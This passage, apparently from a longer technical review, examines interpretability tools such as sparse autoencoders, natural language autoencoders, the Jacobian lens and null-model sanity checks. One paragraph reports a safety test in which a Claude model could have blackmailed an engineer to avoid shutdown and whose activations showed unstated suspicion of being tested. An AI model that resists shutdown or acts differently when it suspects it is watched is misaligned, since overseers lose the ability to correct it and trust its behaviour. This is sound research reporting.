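When a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a sum of dictionary items, each item has a multiplier called a *latent*, which is zero for most items. Write x for the activations, f(x) for the list of latents and x̂ for the sum. In the form given by *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), training looks for the dictionary, and the rule for computing latents, that minimise the average of

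‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁.

The first term of the dictionary's training loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is the total size of the latents multiplied by a chosen weight λ. The second term is the tool's prior, because it gives explanations with few active latents a smaller penalty. Neither term depends on what the language model later does with the activations.

The effect is easiest to calculate for an orthonormal dictionary, whose items all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so that each signal can be handled separately. If x contains an amount a of some item and λ is 0.4, the best latent f is the non-negative number that minimises (a − f)² + 0.4f. That number is a − 0.2 when a is above 0.2, and zero otherwise. A signal of size 1 therefore gives a latent of 0.8, while 100 signals of size 0.2 all give zero, even though their total squared size is 100 ×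 0.04 = 4, four times that of the signal of size 1.

Together, the lost signals could matter a great deal. Suppose a later layer reads the activations along a direction of length 1, with a weight of 0.1 on each of the 100 items. It would get a value of 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, twice the size of the surviving signal. If the 100 signals always occurred together, training could give that direction its own item, which would survive as 1.8. The signals most likely to be lost are therefore weak ones that occur in ever-changing combinations.

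Newer designs use different rules for dropping signals. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k at 1, it would keep the large signal at full size and still drop the 100 small ones. A JumpReLU autoencoder is trained with a fixed penalty for each active latent, whatever its size. With a penalty of 0.4, keeping a signal lowers the loss only if its square exceeds 0.4, so anything smaller than about 0.63 is dropped.

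Sparsity can also distort the features that a dictionary reports. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with five known features, an average of two of which were present at a time. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five features perfectly. When the average was 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included a bit of the first.

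A dictionary that is too small causes a related problem, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) traces to minimizing squared error. Suppose a single latent has to cover the two features "animal" and "dog", and half of the animals in the data are dogs. The direction with the lowest squared error is animal + 0.62 × dog, which is neither feature. Someone inspecting this latent might suspect an unfamiliar concept, although the model has two ordinary ones.

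### What the reconstruction leaves out

The error x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the autoencoder leaves out. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this error from the original activations with a linear map, which computes each entry of the error as a weighted sum of the activations. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder.

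If a dictionary has no item for a feature, the whole feature ends up in the error, and a linear map can pick it out. The part of the error that a linear map can predict therefore probably includes ordinary features that a larger dictionary would capture, and this part shrank as dictionaries grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part hardly changed across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same.

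Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and produced less interpretable features. The unpredictable part still affects the model's predictions. When the researchers replaced the activations with the original autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text less well, and each part of the error contributed to this decline roughly in proportion to its size.

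The unpredictable part might contain structure that no sparse sum can express, or it might come from the autoencoder choosing poor latents. A slower search for better latents reduced it very slightly, which counts against the second explanation. Predicting from the outputs of autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more, so some of it is related to content those dictionaries had already captured. These results don't show whether people could understand the rest.

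### Latents that are active too often

Some latents, which researchers call *dense*, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). They are hard to name because the texts that activate them seem to have little in common. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) treated large numbers of them as a warning sign. An autoencoder with many active latents may simply learn the directions in which activations vary most, and the autoencoders with the largest numbers of dense latents seemed noticeably less interpretable.

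Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents often reflect something real in the model. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. Dense latents therefore depend on something in the activations and are not just accidents of training.

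Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The split is therefore an artifact of the autoencoder, though the quantity itself is part of the model.

Several dense latents have simple functions. Some track how far the current token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others, near the output, make the model more or less likely to continue with a token that starts with a particular letter. One group seemed meaningless at first because its activity followed no obvious pattern and it promoted odd token fragments that the model had barely learned to use. Sun and colleagues deleted the directions of these latents one at a time and found that some deletions changed how evenly the model spread its probability over possible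 next tokens. The change was much smaller when they froze a step that rescales the activations. These latents seem to adjust the model's confidence through that step, a function that would have been very hard to guess from a list of example texts.

Another group of latent pairs, in the middle layers, is still ambiguous. These pairs appeared to stand for different topics in different documents. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When the researchers pushed the model along a direction from one of these pairs, its continuation moved towards the topic that the latent had marked in the same document. A language model rated how well these continuations matched example passages. For the strongest pairs, it rated the match unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same document, and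 in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions mark whichever idea is current, so a fixed label would be wrong for them. They could not rule out that each direction has one general meaning that people find hard to interpret. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy blends of sparse features. The deletion experiment cannot show whether they are, because a blend would probably also disappear when its directions were deleted. But the experiment is a good argument against the extra penalties that some designers use to remove dense latents, because the resulting dictionary may leave out something the model uses.

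### How a circle comes apart

The weekday circle that Pierucci and colleagues mention is difficult for a sparse dictionary in another way. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, adding three days to any day means turning three sevenths of the way around. This arithmetic depends on the arrangement of all seven points, which a single direction cannot represent.

With the same circle of radius 1 and penalty weight of 0.4, a dictionary could describe the circle with two axes, which takes four items because latents cannot be negative. The error and penalty would together average about 0.43 per day. With a separate item for each day, the error would be 0.04 and the penalty 0.32, for a total of 0.36. Minimizing the objective therefore favors seven separate items, as long as the dictionary has room for them.

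The resulting latents are easy to name, but a list of them no longer shows that Tuesday follows Monday. To recover the order, a researcher would have to compare the angles between the dictionary items, the only place it is preserved. We can reassemble this circle because we already know the order of the days. If a model used a circular quantity that nobody had thought of, the autoencoder could split it into several latents, each covering one stretch of the circle, and researchers would have no reason to join them.

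The calculation shows only the direction of the objective's effect. How much a trained autoencoder breaks up a circle depends on the size of its dictionary and on everything else it has to represent.

### Labels that a language model can supply

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of items, so researchers usually get a language model to label them. Šekrst and Geld describe the usual procedure, in which a person or a model looks at the inputs on which an item is most active and notes what they have in common. A label may fit these inputs well and still fail on new data.

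One way to test whether an item has a recognisable meaning is to give a judge several passages that activate it and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this test on a model that predicts protein structures. Each trial had four genuine examples and one intruder, so guessing would give 20% correct. The paper counted a latent as interpretable if the judge was right at least half of the time. Under a looser criterion, that the judge do significantly better than chance, 61 of the 141 latents tested would have counted. With the typical 42 trials per latent, the judge can meet that criterion by getting only about a third of the answers right. How much of a model looks interpretable therefore depends on which standard one picks.

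The choice of latents also affects the results. An earlier version of the same comparison used frequently active latents, almost none of which had a clear meaning, and found no difference between the groups. The later test concentrated on less active latents, which was reasonable for testing whether latents that reappear in repeated training are easier to interpret. But a reader who saw only the later results would overestimate how interpretable the dictionary is.

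A low score can mean that the latent mixes unrelated things, or that its examples share something the judge doesn't recognise. Researchers who discard every low-scoring latent lose both kinds. A high score doesn't show that a latent has much effect on the model's computation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which latents matched recognisable properties of the input but had little such effect.

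### Descriptions in ordinary English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with English text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations at one token and writes a description of them. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and approximately recreates the activations. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, as with a sparse autoencoder. For three of Anthropic's Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

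That objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got readable text by first training both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. They also added a penalty that limited later drift. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

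The two copies could still have used a private code within readable sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the descriptions seem to convey information mainly through their ordinary meaning.

Descriptions without private words are easier to read, but they limit what the tool can convey. If a model used a distinction that English lacks, the verbalizer would most naturally express it with a private word. Without one, it has to use a cluster of partial descriptions or omit the distinction. An omitted distinction may be part of the 20% to 40% of variation that the reconstruction doesn't capture. That share isn't an estimate of how much content has no name, though, because descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens and must also leave out plenty of ordinary detail.

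The tool has been most useful for familiar content that the model does not mention. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion that the situation was a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions tended to contain fewer signs of such suspicion.

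*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for other knowledge that a model can't or won't state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. In all of these cases, people had to know what to call the hidden content before they looked for it, because otherwise they could not have scored the descriptions. Success on such tests is therefore little evidence that the method would reveal a concept that has no name.

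The descriptions also contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. This advice is sensible for familiar content, but a verbalizer that lacked a word for something might describe it differently each time, and a reader following the advice would dismiss those descriptions as errors.

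We have no independent record of the model's computation to settle such cases. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* makes this point about deliberately bad explanations, such as the claim that a model reading a baking recipe is processing a text about dogs. The post calls such a claim "implausible" rather than "false" because nobody can completely rule it out.

Interventions provide some evidence that the descriptions are connected to the computation. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned the word before the model wrote it. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended in roughly half of the attempts. The result supports the description of the planned rhyme,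 but this test can't reveal anything the description left out.

### A ranked list of words

The Jacobian lens, presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, it uses the matrix

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>],

where h<sub>ℓ</sub> stands for the activations at that layer and h<sub>final</sub> for those at the last layer. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second, at the same token and at later ones. E is the average over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

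The lens can reveal an unstated step in the model's reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the readout but not in the prompt or the answer. Replacing the spider component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Averaging makes the lens miss some content. Suppose a direction makes "yes" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens doesn't link it to "yes", even though it affects the answer every time. The lens also ranks the vocabulary for any list of numbers, including random ones, so it would produce a list of words even for a concept that has no name.

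Most of the words are single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate entries that the reader has to combine. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores whole phrases against an activation, which helps with such cases, but a person or a program must still supply the phrases.

The components that the lens can read account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. The rest can include familiar quantities, such as a character count, that the model uses in a form the lens doesn't show. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of roughly equal length, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the model had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing the components for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the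 sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where it broke the lines.

Some readouts make no sense to people. The paper leaves open whether this comes from the averaging, from concepts that have no single-token name, or from meaningful content that readers fail to recognise. Readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable, and the researchers partly checked this without the lens by feeding the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about the depth at which readouts become meaningful, the activations jumped from one country to the other. This suggests that something in the model changes at that depth, although the earlier layers may still contain content that the lens can't read.

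### Looking for structure before meaning

Pierucci and colleagues think such filters explain why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts. Models could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers mostly report concepts like sentiment, refusal and grammatical number. They compare this puzzle to Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials, and their explanation is that researchers have mostly looked for familiar things. A probe needs examples that people have already labelled, and even when a method starts without labels, researchers usually accept its results only after finding a readable label for them.

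Pierucci and colleagues describe the methods largely correctly, but we can't tell from a biased search how much it has missed. Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they may use mostly human concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues expect a large overlap. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and conjectures that models have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. It argues that interpretability research seems to depend on some version of this conjecture being true. That explains why researchers might adopt the conjecture, but it isn't evidence for it.

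Pierucci and colleagues use a counting argument to show that there is room for alien concepts. They define a property of a model's internal state as any set of possible states. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets, but people can write only countably many descriptions with a finite alphabet. Some properties therefore have no description.

Real networks have finitely many states, but their possible properties still vastly outnumber the descriptions we can write. Twenty on-off units have 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possible states. The number of properties is 2 raised to the power of 2<sup>20</sup>, which has more than 315,000 digits. With 100 different symbols, there are only about 10<sup>2000</sup> descriptions of up to 1,000 characters, so almost all of this system's properties are impossible to describe within that length.

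This argument is about possible distinctions, and nearly all of them are arbitrary groupings of states that no network would use. It applies equally to 20 light switches. Pierucci and colleagues accept that counting cannot show which distinctions a trained model uses. Another reason it cannot is that anything a real network computes has a finite description, which can be given by writing down the relevant weights and the threshold at which a unit becomes active. The distinctions that matter are therefore all describable in this sense. People may still not understand the description, but the counting argument does not address understanding.

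The more practical part of the paper is a plan for studying a structure before anyone can name it. Researchers would first look for a direction, region or other pattern that recurs reliably across prompts. They would then change it and compare the effects with those of same-sized changes in random directions. Any measurable effect would count, even a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter "a". The tests should use fresh data, because searching through many patterns and possible effects will turn up some striking matches by luck. Researchers could also map which other patterns lie close to the structure. A good candidate for an alien concept would stay stable across these tests while attempts to label it repeatedly failed or produced conflicting labels.

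Pierucci and colleagues have not carried out this plan. The researchers who studied dense latents came fairly close to its first steps, since they started with latents that people could not interpret and then intervened on some of them. The latents they explained turned out to have familiar functions. However, they found many of those functions by checking for familiar things such as sentence position, parts of speech and first letters, and most of the dense latents remain unexplained.

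Researchers also haven't tested whether the plan could tell an alien concept from a tool artifact. For example, a second autoencoder of the same size, trained on the same data, would probably also learn the latent that mixed "animal" with "dog". Changing that latent would have real, repeatable effects because it would change two features that the model uses, and labellers might well disagree about what it meant. It would look like a good candidate for an alien concept until someone trained a larger dictionary that separated the two features. The plan calls for independent methods to confirm a structure, but methods with the same bias toward few parts could repeat the mistake. It also has no rule for how long researchers should search for a name before concluding that people have no adequate concept.

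## Testing the tool where the answer is already known

Researchers can check an interpretability tool on a network where they already know the right answer. This is useful when nobody can name a latent, because inspecting it further won't show whether it comes from the model or the dictionary. One option is to run the tool on a *null model*, a system known to lack the mechanism they are looking for, such as a network with random weights. If the tool still produces a convincing explanation, a similar explanation of a trained network is poor evidence that the network learned anything. Researchers can also build a network that has to work in a particular way and check whether the tool detects this.

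### Saliency maps of untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers. They worked block by block from the output down, and after 17 steps no trained weights remained. At each step they recomputed the attribution maps for the same photographs. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

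The raw gradient and Grad-CAM did change. *Guided Backpropagation*, which computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Its maps are crisp and attractive, but they look very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

Integrated Gradients was harder to judge. This method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph, then multiplies the total by the pixel values. A bird was still recognisable in its maps after several blocks were randomised, because multiplying by the pixel values lets the photograph show through. Random gradients scramble the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with the signs kept, the rank correlation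 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop after randomising only the last layer. Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test if one keeps the signs, but does badly if one looks only at brightness, as most people do.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing about which digit was which. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because a network has to tell the images apart to memorise an arbitrary label for each one, and on a black background only the digit differs.

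### Objections to the weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) make a similar complaint about the test with random weights in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a picture contains a single object, a random network may respond mainly to that object because there is little else in the picture. The trained network's map should highlight the object too, so the two maps can look alike even if the tool is working perfectly.

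Yona and Greenfeld therefore used pictures with two objects. For pictures of a digit and a geometric shape, they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In a harder version, they put an espresso beside a baboon and trained the network to ignore the baboon. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both. These results come from example maps, so they can't be used to judge how reliable the method is, but they do refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network altogether. The raw gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld suspected that the test is too weak to choose between methods.

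Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures change. A common measure of similarity between two maps, A and B, contains the factor

(2σ<sub>AB</sub> + C) / (σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² + C),

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For two unrelated maps of pure noise the covariance is about zero, and so is the factor. A program that prints fresh random pixels every time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients resemble noise, so some of their advantage over smoother methods may come from that.

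Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map will leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising one layer may change very little, and an accurate map should then change very little too. They found that the class scores of one such network, ResNet-34, remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

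These objections are not equally serious. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test to reject methods, and explicitly not to judge existing ones, so useless noise can pass without contradicting them. The objection about lower layers is more serious, but it doesn't cover the end of the procedure, when every layer is random and Guided Backpropagation still gives much the same map. Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies even then. None of the critics disputes the principle that a map which doesn't depend on the network can't explain it. When a map stays much the same after the weights are randomized, the sensible next step is to repeat the test on a picture where the trained and random networks ought to differ.

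### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and some matched by chance.

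*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon demonstration on BERT, a widely studied language model, after giving it random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with positive or negative sentiment. Several passed the usual 5% threshold. With no real effect, 200 independent tests would produce about ten such results by chance. The paper deliberately left out the standard correction for multiple tests, which would remove most or all of these correlations.

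A probe trained on the random network's activations also did better than guessing, probably not by luck. A random BERT still gives each word its own fixed vector, so the average over a sentence carries some information about which words were in it. A probe can then learn that some words appear mostly in bad reviews. Its correct predictions are therefore not evidence that the model itself computed the sentiment.

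Comparing a probe with guessing is therefore not enough. The paper proposes training the same probe on many re-initialised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that match or beat the trained network) / (1 + number of copies).

Suppose there are 19 copies and the trained network outscores them all. Then p = 1/20, or 0.05, because if training had made no difference, each of the 20 networks would be equally likely to come first. If one copy had matched the trained network's score, p would be 2/20. The lowest possible p is 0.05 with 19 copies and 1/101 with 100. Someone who tests 12 layers and applies the usual correction for multiple tests needs a p of 0.05/12 or less, which takes at least 239 copies.

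The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap. Suppose the probe is right 82% of the time on the trained network. Then p is 1/20 whether the best of the 19 copies reaches 81.5% or only 55%. In the first case, nearly everything the probe reads was available without training. Comparing 82% only with the 50% expected from guessing would suggest that training added 32 points, when it added half a point over the best copy.

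Sentiment probes on the real BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. They were not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies at any layer, although the gap grew towards the end of the network. Part-of-speech probes were significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the words and survives a pass through random layers.

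How to interpret the comparison also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations, which suggested that the model contained something like a map of the world. The salmon paper tested this on a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised everything except the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was far larger than chance would explain. So the layers had learned something about geography, but a large part of the map was already in the embeddings. This null model shows what the later layers add. Because the embeddings are also a product of training, a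 researcher who wanted to know what training adds would have to randomise them too.

### Giving a probe meaningless labels

A *control task* keeps the network the same but changes what the probe is trained to predict. For instance, researchers might assign every word an arbitrary label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its success reflects its ability to memorise, or patterns in the list of labels, more than it reflects the network.

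In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran controls of this kind on BERT's embeddings. They trained small models to predict properties that people associate with a word, using three published lists. Then they replaced the properties with an equally sparse random assignment, and with random numbers. They also predicted each list from itself to find the best score the method could reach.

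| List of properties | Real | Shuffled | Random numbers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In the table, the shuffled scores are well under half as high as the real ones, although the paper describes them as nearly the same. This suggests that a substantial part of each score, but less than half, comes from the structure of the lists.

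Two more controls are weaker than they look. Abdelhalim and colleagues gave words the wrong category but left all their other properties correct, so we should expect only a small drop in the McRae score, which fell from 0.25 to 0.23. They also replaced the values in one list with differences in word length and still got a high correlation. A control works as a null model only if the embeddings lack the information being tested, and BERT's embeddings may well carry word length even though it has nothing to do with meaning.

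### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-weight test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. For 100 latents from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to judge which tokens activated the latent. The scores for trained and random transformers were close, especially in the larger models. As a check, the researchers also ran the trained models with a fresh random vector replacing each occurrence of a word. Those scores were near chance, so the measure can detect some kinds of nonsense.

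Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there stand for more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, and many latents responded to just one or a few tokens. A description like "active on this word" is easy to write and check, which helps explain why the descriptions for the random transformers were often accurate. These latents reflect a real property of a random transformer, which keeps different words apart.

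A good result at random weights is therefore not always a tool artifact. The structure may lie in the data. Language is sparse, in the sense that any short passage uses few of the available words and topics. Write an activation as x = Dz, where z is a long list of amounts that are mostly zero and D holds the direction for each. A layer of random weights W turns x into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same list and just as sparse. A sparse autoencoder can still find z if the new directions remain distinct enough.

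The architecture may contribute too, as it did to the grain in attribution maps, which also appeared in an untrained ResNet50. When Heap and colleagues passed several kinds of data through a small random network with ReLUs, the output was often easier to describe sparsely than the input. They don't know which cause matters more in transformers. They cite earlier work on chess games, where autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess ideas, such as a knight fork, may not be sparse in game records the way rare words are in text. If so, a random network is a more demanding comparison for language than for chess.

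Autoencoders may still find something extra in trained models; Heap and colleagues claim only that the average description score fails to show it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem when they kept a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary items were fixed random directions. In another, random weights determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, the items could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. When the researchers used latents to make targeted changes to the model's knowledge, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73, against 0.72 for normal ones.

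These numbers cast doubt on the scores, but they don't mean that normal dictionaries are no better than random ones, because every version still learned something. The 0.8 limit in particular lets a dictionary stay "near random" and still point noticeably towards the right features. Let r be an item's random starting direction and f a real feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. The item 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

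### Planting the answer

A null model can reveal that a tool finds things that aren't there, but to learn whether the tool misses things, researchers need a system whose contents they chose. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 present at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (one found only 3). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation, so the difference didn't show up in this standard measure of quality.

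Planting an answer in a real image classifier is harder, because the network might ignore a watermark added to every picture of one class and still classify by the animals. The coloured squares that Dembinsky and colleagues added to pictures of clothing could have been ignored in the same way, though their accuracy tests showed that the networks did come to rely on the squares. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) prevented this in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They assigned labels by coin toss to photographs of two bird species, then altered every picture with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. The birds therefore carried no information about the label. A network that ignored the alteration would be right about half the time, and its chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right would be far below one in a trillion.

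Of the 100 trained networks, 70 passed 95%. An attribution map for such a network should put nearly all its weight on the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best. It estimates how much each part of an image contributes by combining that part with different selections of the others. On average, it put 69% of the weight on regions that covered 40% of the picture, while a random map would have put 40% there. The methods detected a watermark more easily than its absence, although the absence was the evidence in half of the pictures. Someone looking at the map of an unmarked picture could easily conclude that the network had relied on the bird.

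Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They labeled the reviews at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only have done by using the articles. Yet its attention weights, which many people read as a measure of importance, gave the articles 8.6% of the total, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Models that must select a few words and classify the review from those alone did much better, and nearly all of them selected mostly articles. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of "dry run" before anyone applies a tool to the model they care about, since auditors often use such tools to look for hidden shortcuts.

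Zhou and colleagues' test leaves room for a partial defence of the map. The gradient may correctly register the network's slight responses to pixels that don't help predict the label, as with the noisy corner that Kim and colleagues studied. Zhou and colleagues reply that such pixels can distract a network only slightly if it is right 95% of the time, and that users mainly need to know where the accuracy comes from. This seems right for someone auditing a classifier, but it assumes a particular purpose for the maps.

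### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this ambiguity by modifying VGG16 so that the weights leading from the lower rows of its last grid of activations were permanently zero. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, therefore could not affect the answer. The network still learned to classify photographs reasonably well. The right class was among its top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% without the change.

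They then showed it pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the part it couldn't see. Grad-CAM wrongly highlighted both because it gives the whole grid of activations in each channel of the last layers a single weight, the average of the gradient over all positions. For a grid with just two positions, top and bottom, each with an activation of 3, the gradient might be (1, 0) if only the top affects the score. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying both activations by 0.5 gives the map (1.5, 1.5). A related method, HiResCAM, multiplies position by position and gets (3, 0).

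| Method | Strength of the map in the unseen part |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 |

The figures compare the size of the map's values in the unseen part with their size over the whole picture, on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better. An evenly grey map, which doesn't depend on the network, would score about 49 because the calculation squares the values first. Grad-CAM scores less than half that, while EigenCAM does no better than the grey map.

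The highlight at the bottom is therefore a tool artifact. Yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues. That test can show that a map depends on the network, but not that the map describes the network correctly. Grad-CAM passes because random network weights change the gradient, which changes the weight of every grid and therefore the map.

### Only familiar answers can be planted

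People can only plant answers they have thought of. Watermarks, blurred patches and articles are all things that people can name and locate, and a tool may do well on them because its prior suits them. Suppose we test a tool that averages neighbouring pixels. It will highlight a watermark that a network relies on, because a watermark is a connected patch, but it will return a blank map for the alternating four-pixel model described earlier. We can now add that pattern to the test, but not the patterns that nobody has thought of.

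The artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues have the same limitation, because each is a sum of a few separate directions, the structure a sparse autoencoder assumes. TopK's 99.9% result is therefore weak evidence of how TopK would handle a quantity arranged in a circle.

Null models can be used without imagining the mechanism, but they don't help describe it. A latent that blends "animal" with "dog" could easily score higher than every random copy, because a trained model does distinguish animals from other things. And if the score is how well a judge can describe a latent, a truly alien concept would score badly. Heap and colleagues got further by measuring the spread of activity over tokens, which requires no description, but that measure can't be used to distinguish an abstract concept from a jumble of unrelated words.

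Zhou and colleagues suggest planting more realistic features made by generative models, partly to imitate cases in which a network might teach scientists something new. This would widen the range of tests beyond watermarks and blurring, but the generative models would still have learned to produce those features from pictures and text that people already had.

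## Predictive image patterns that people cannot see

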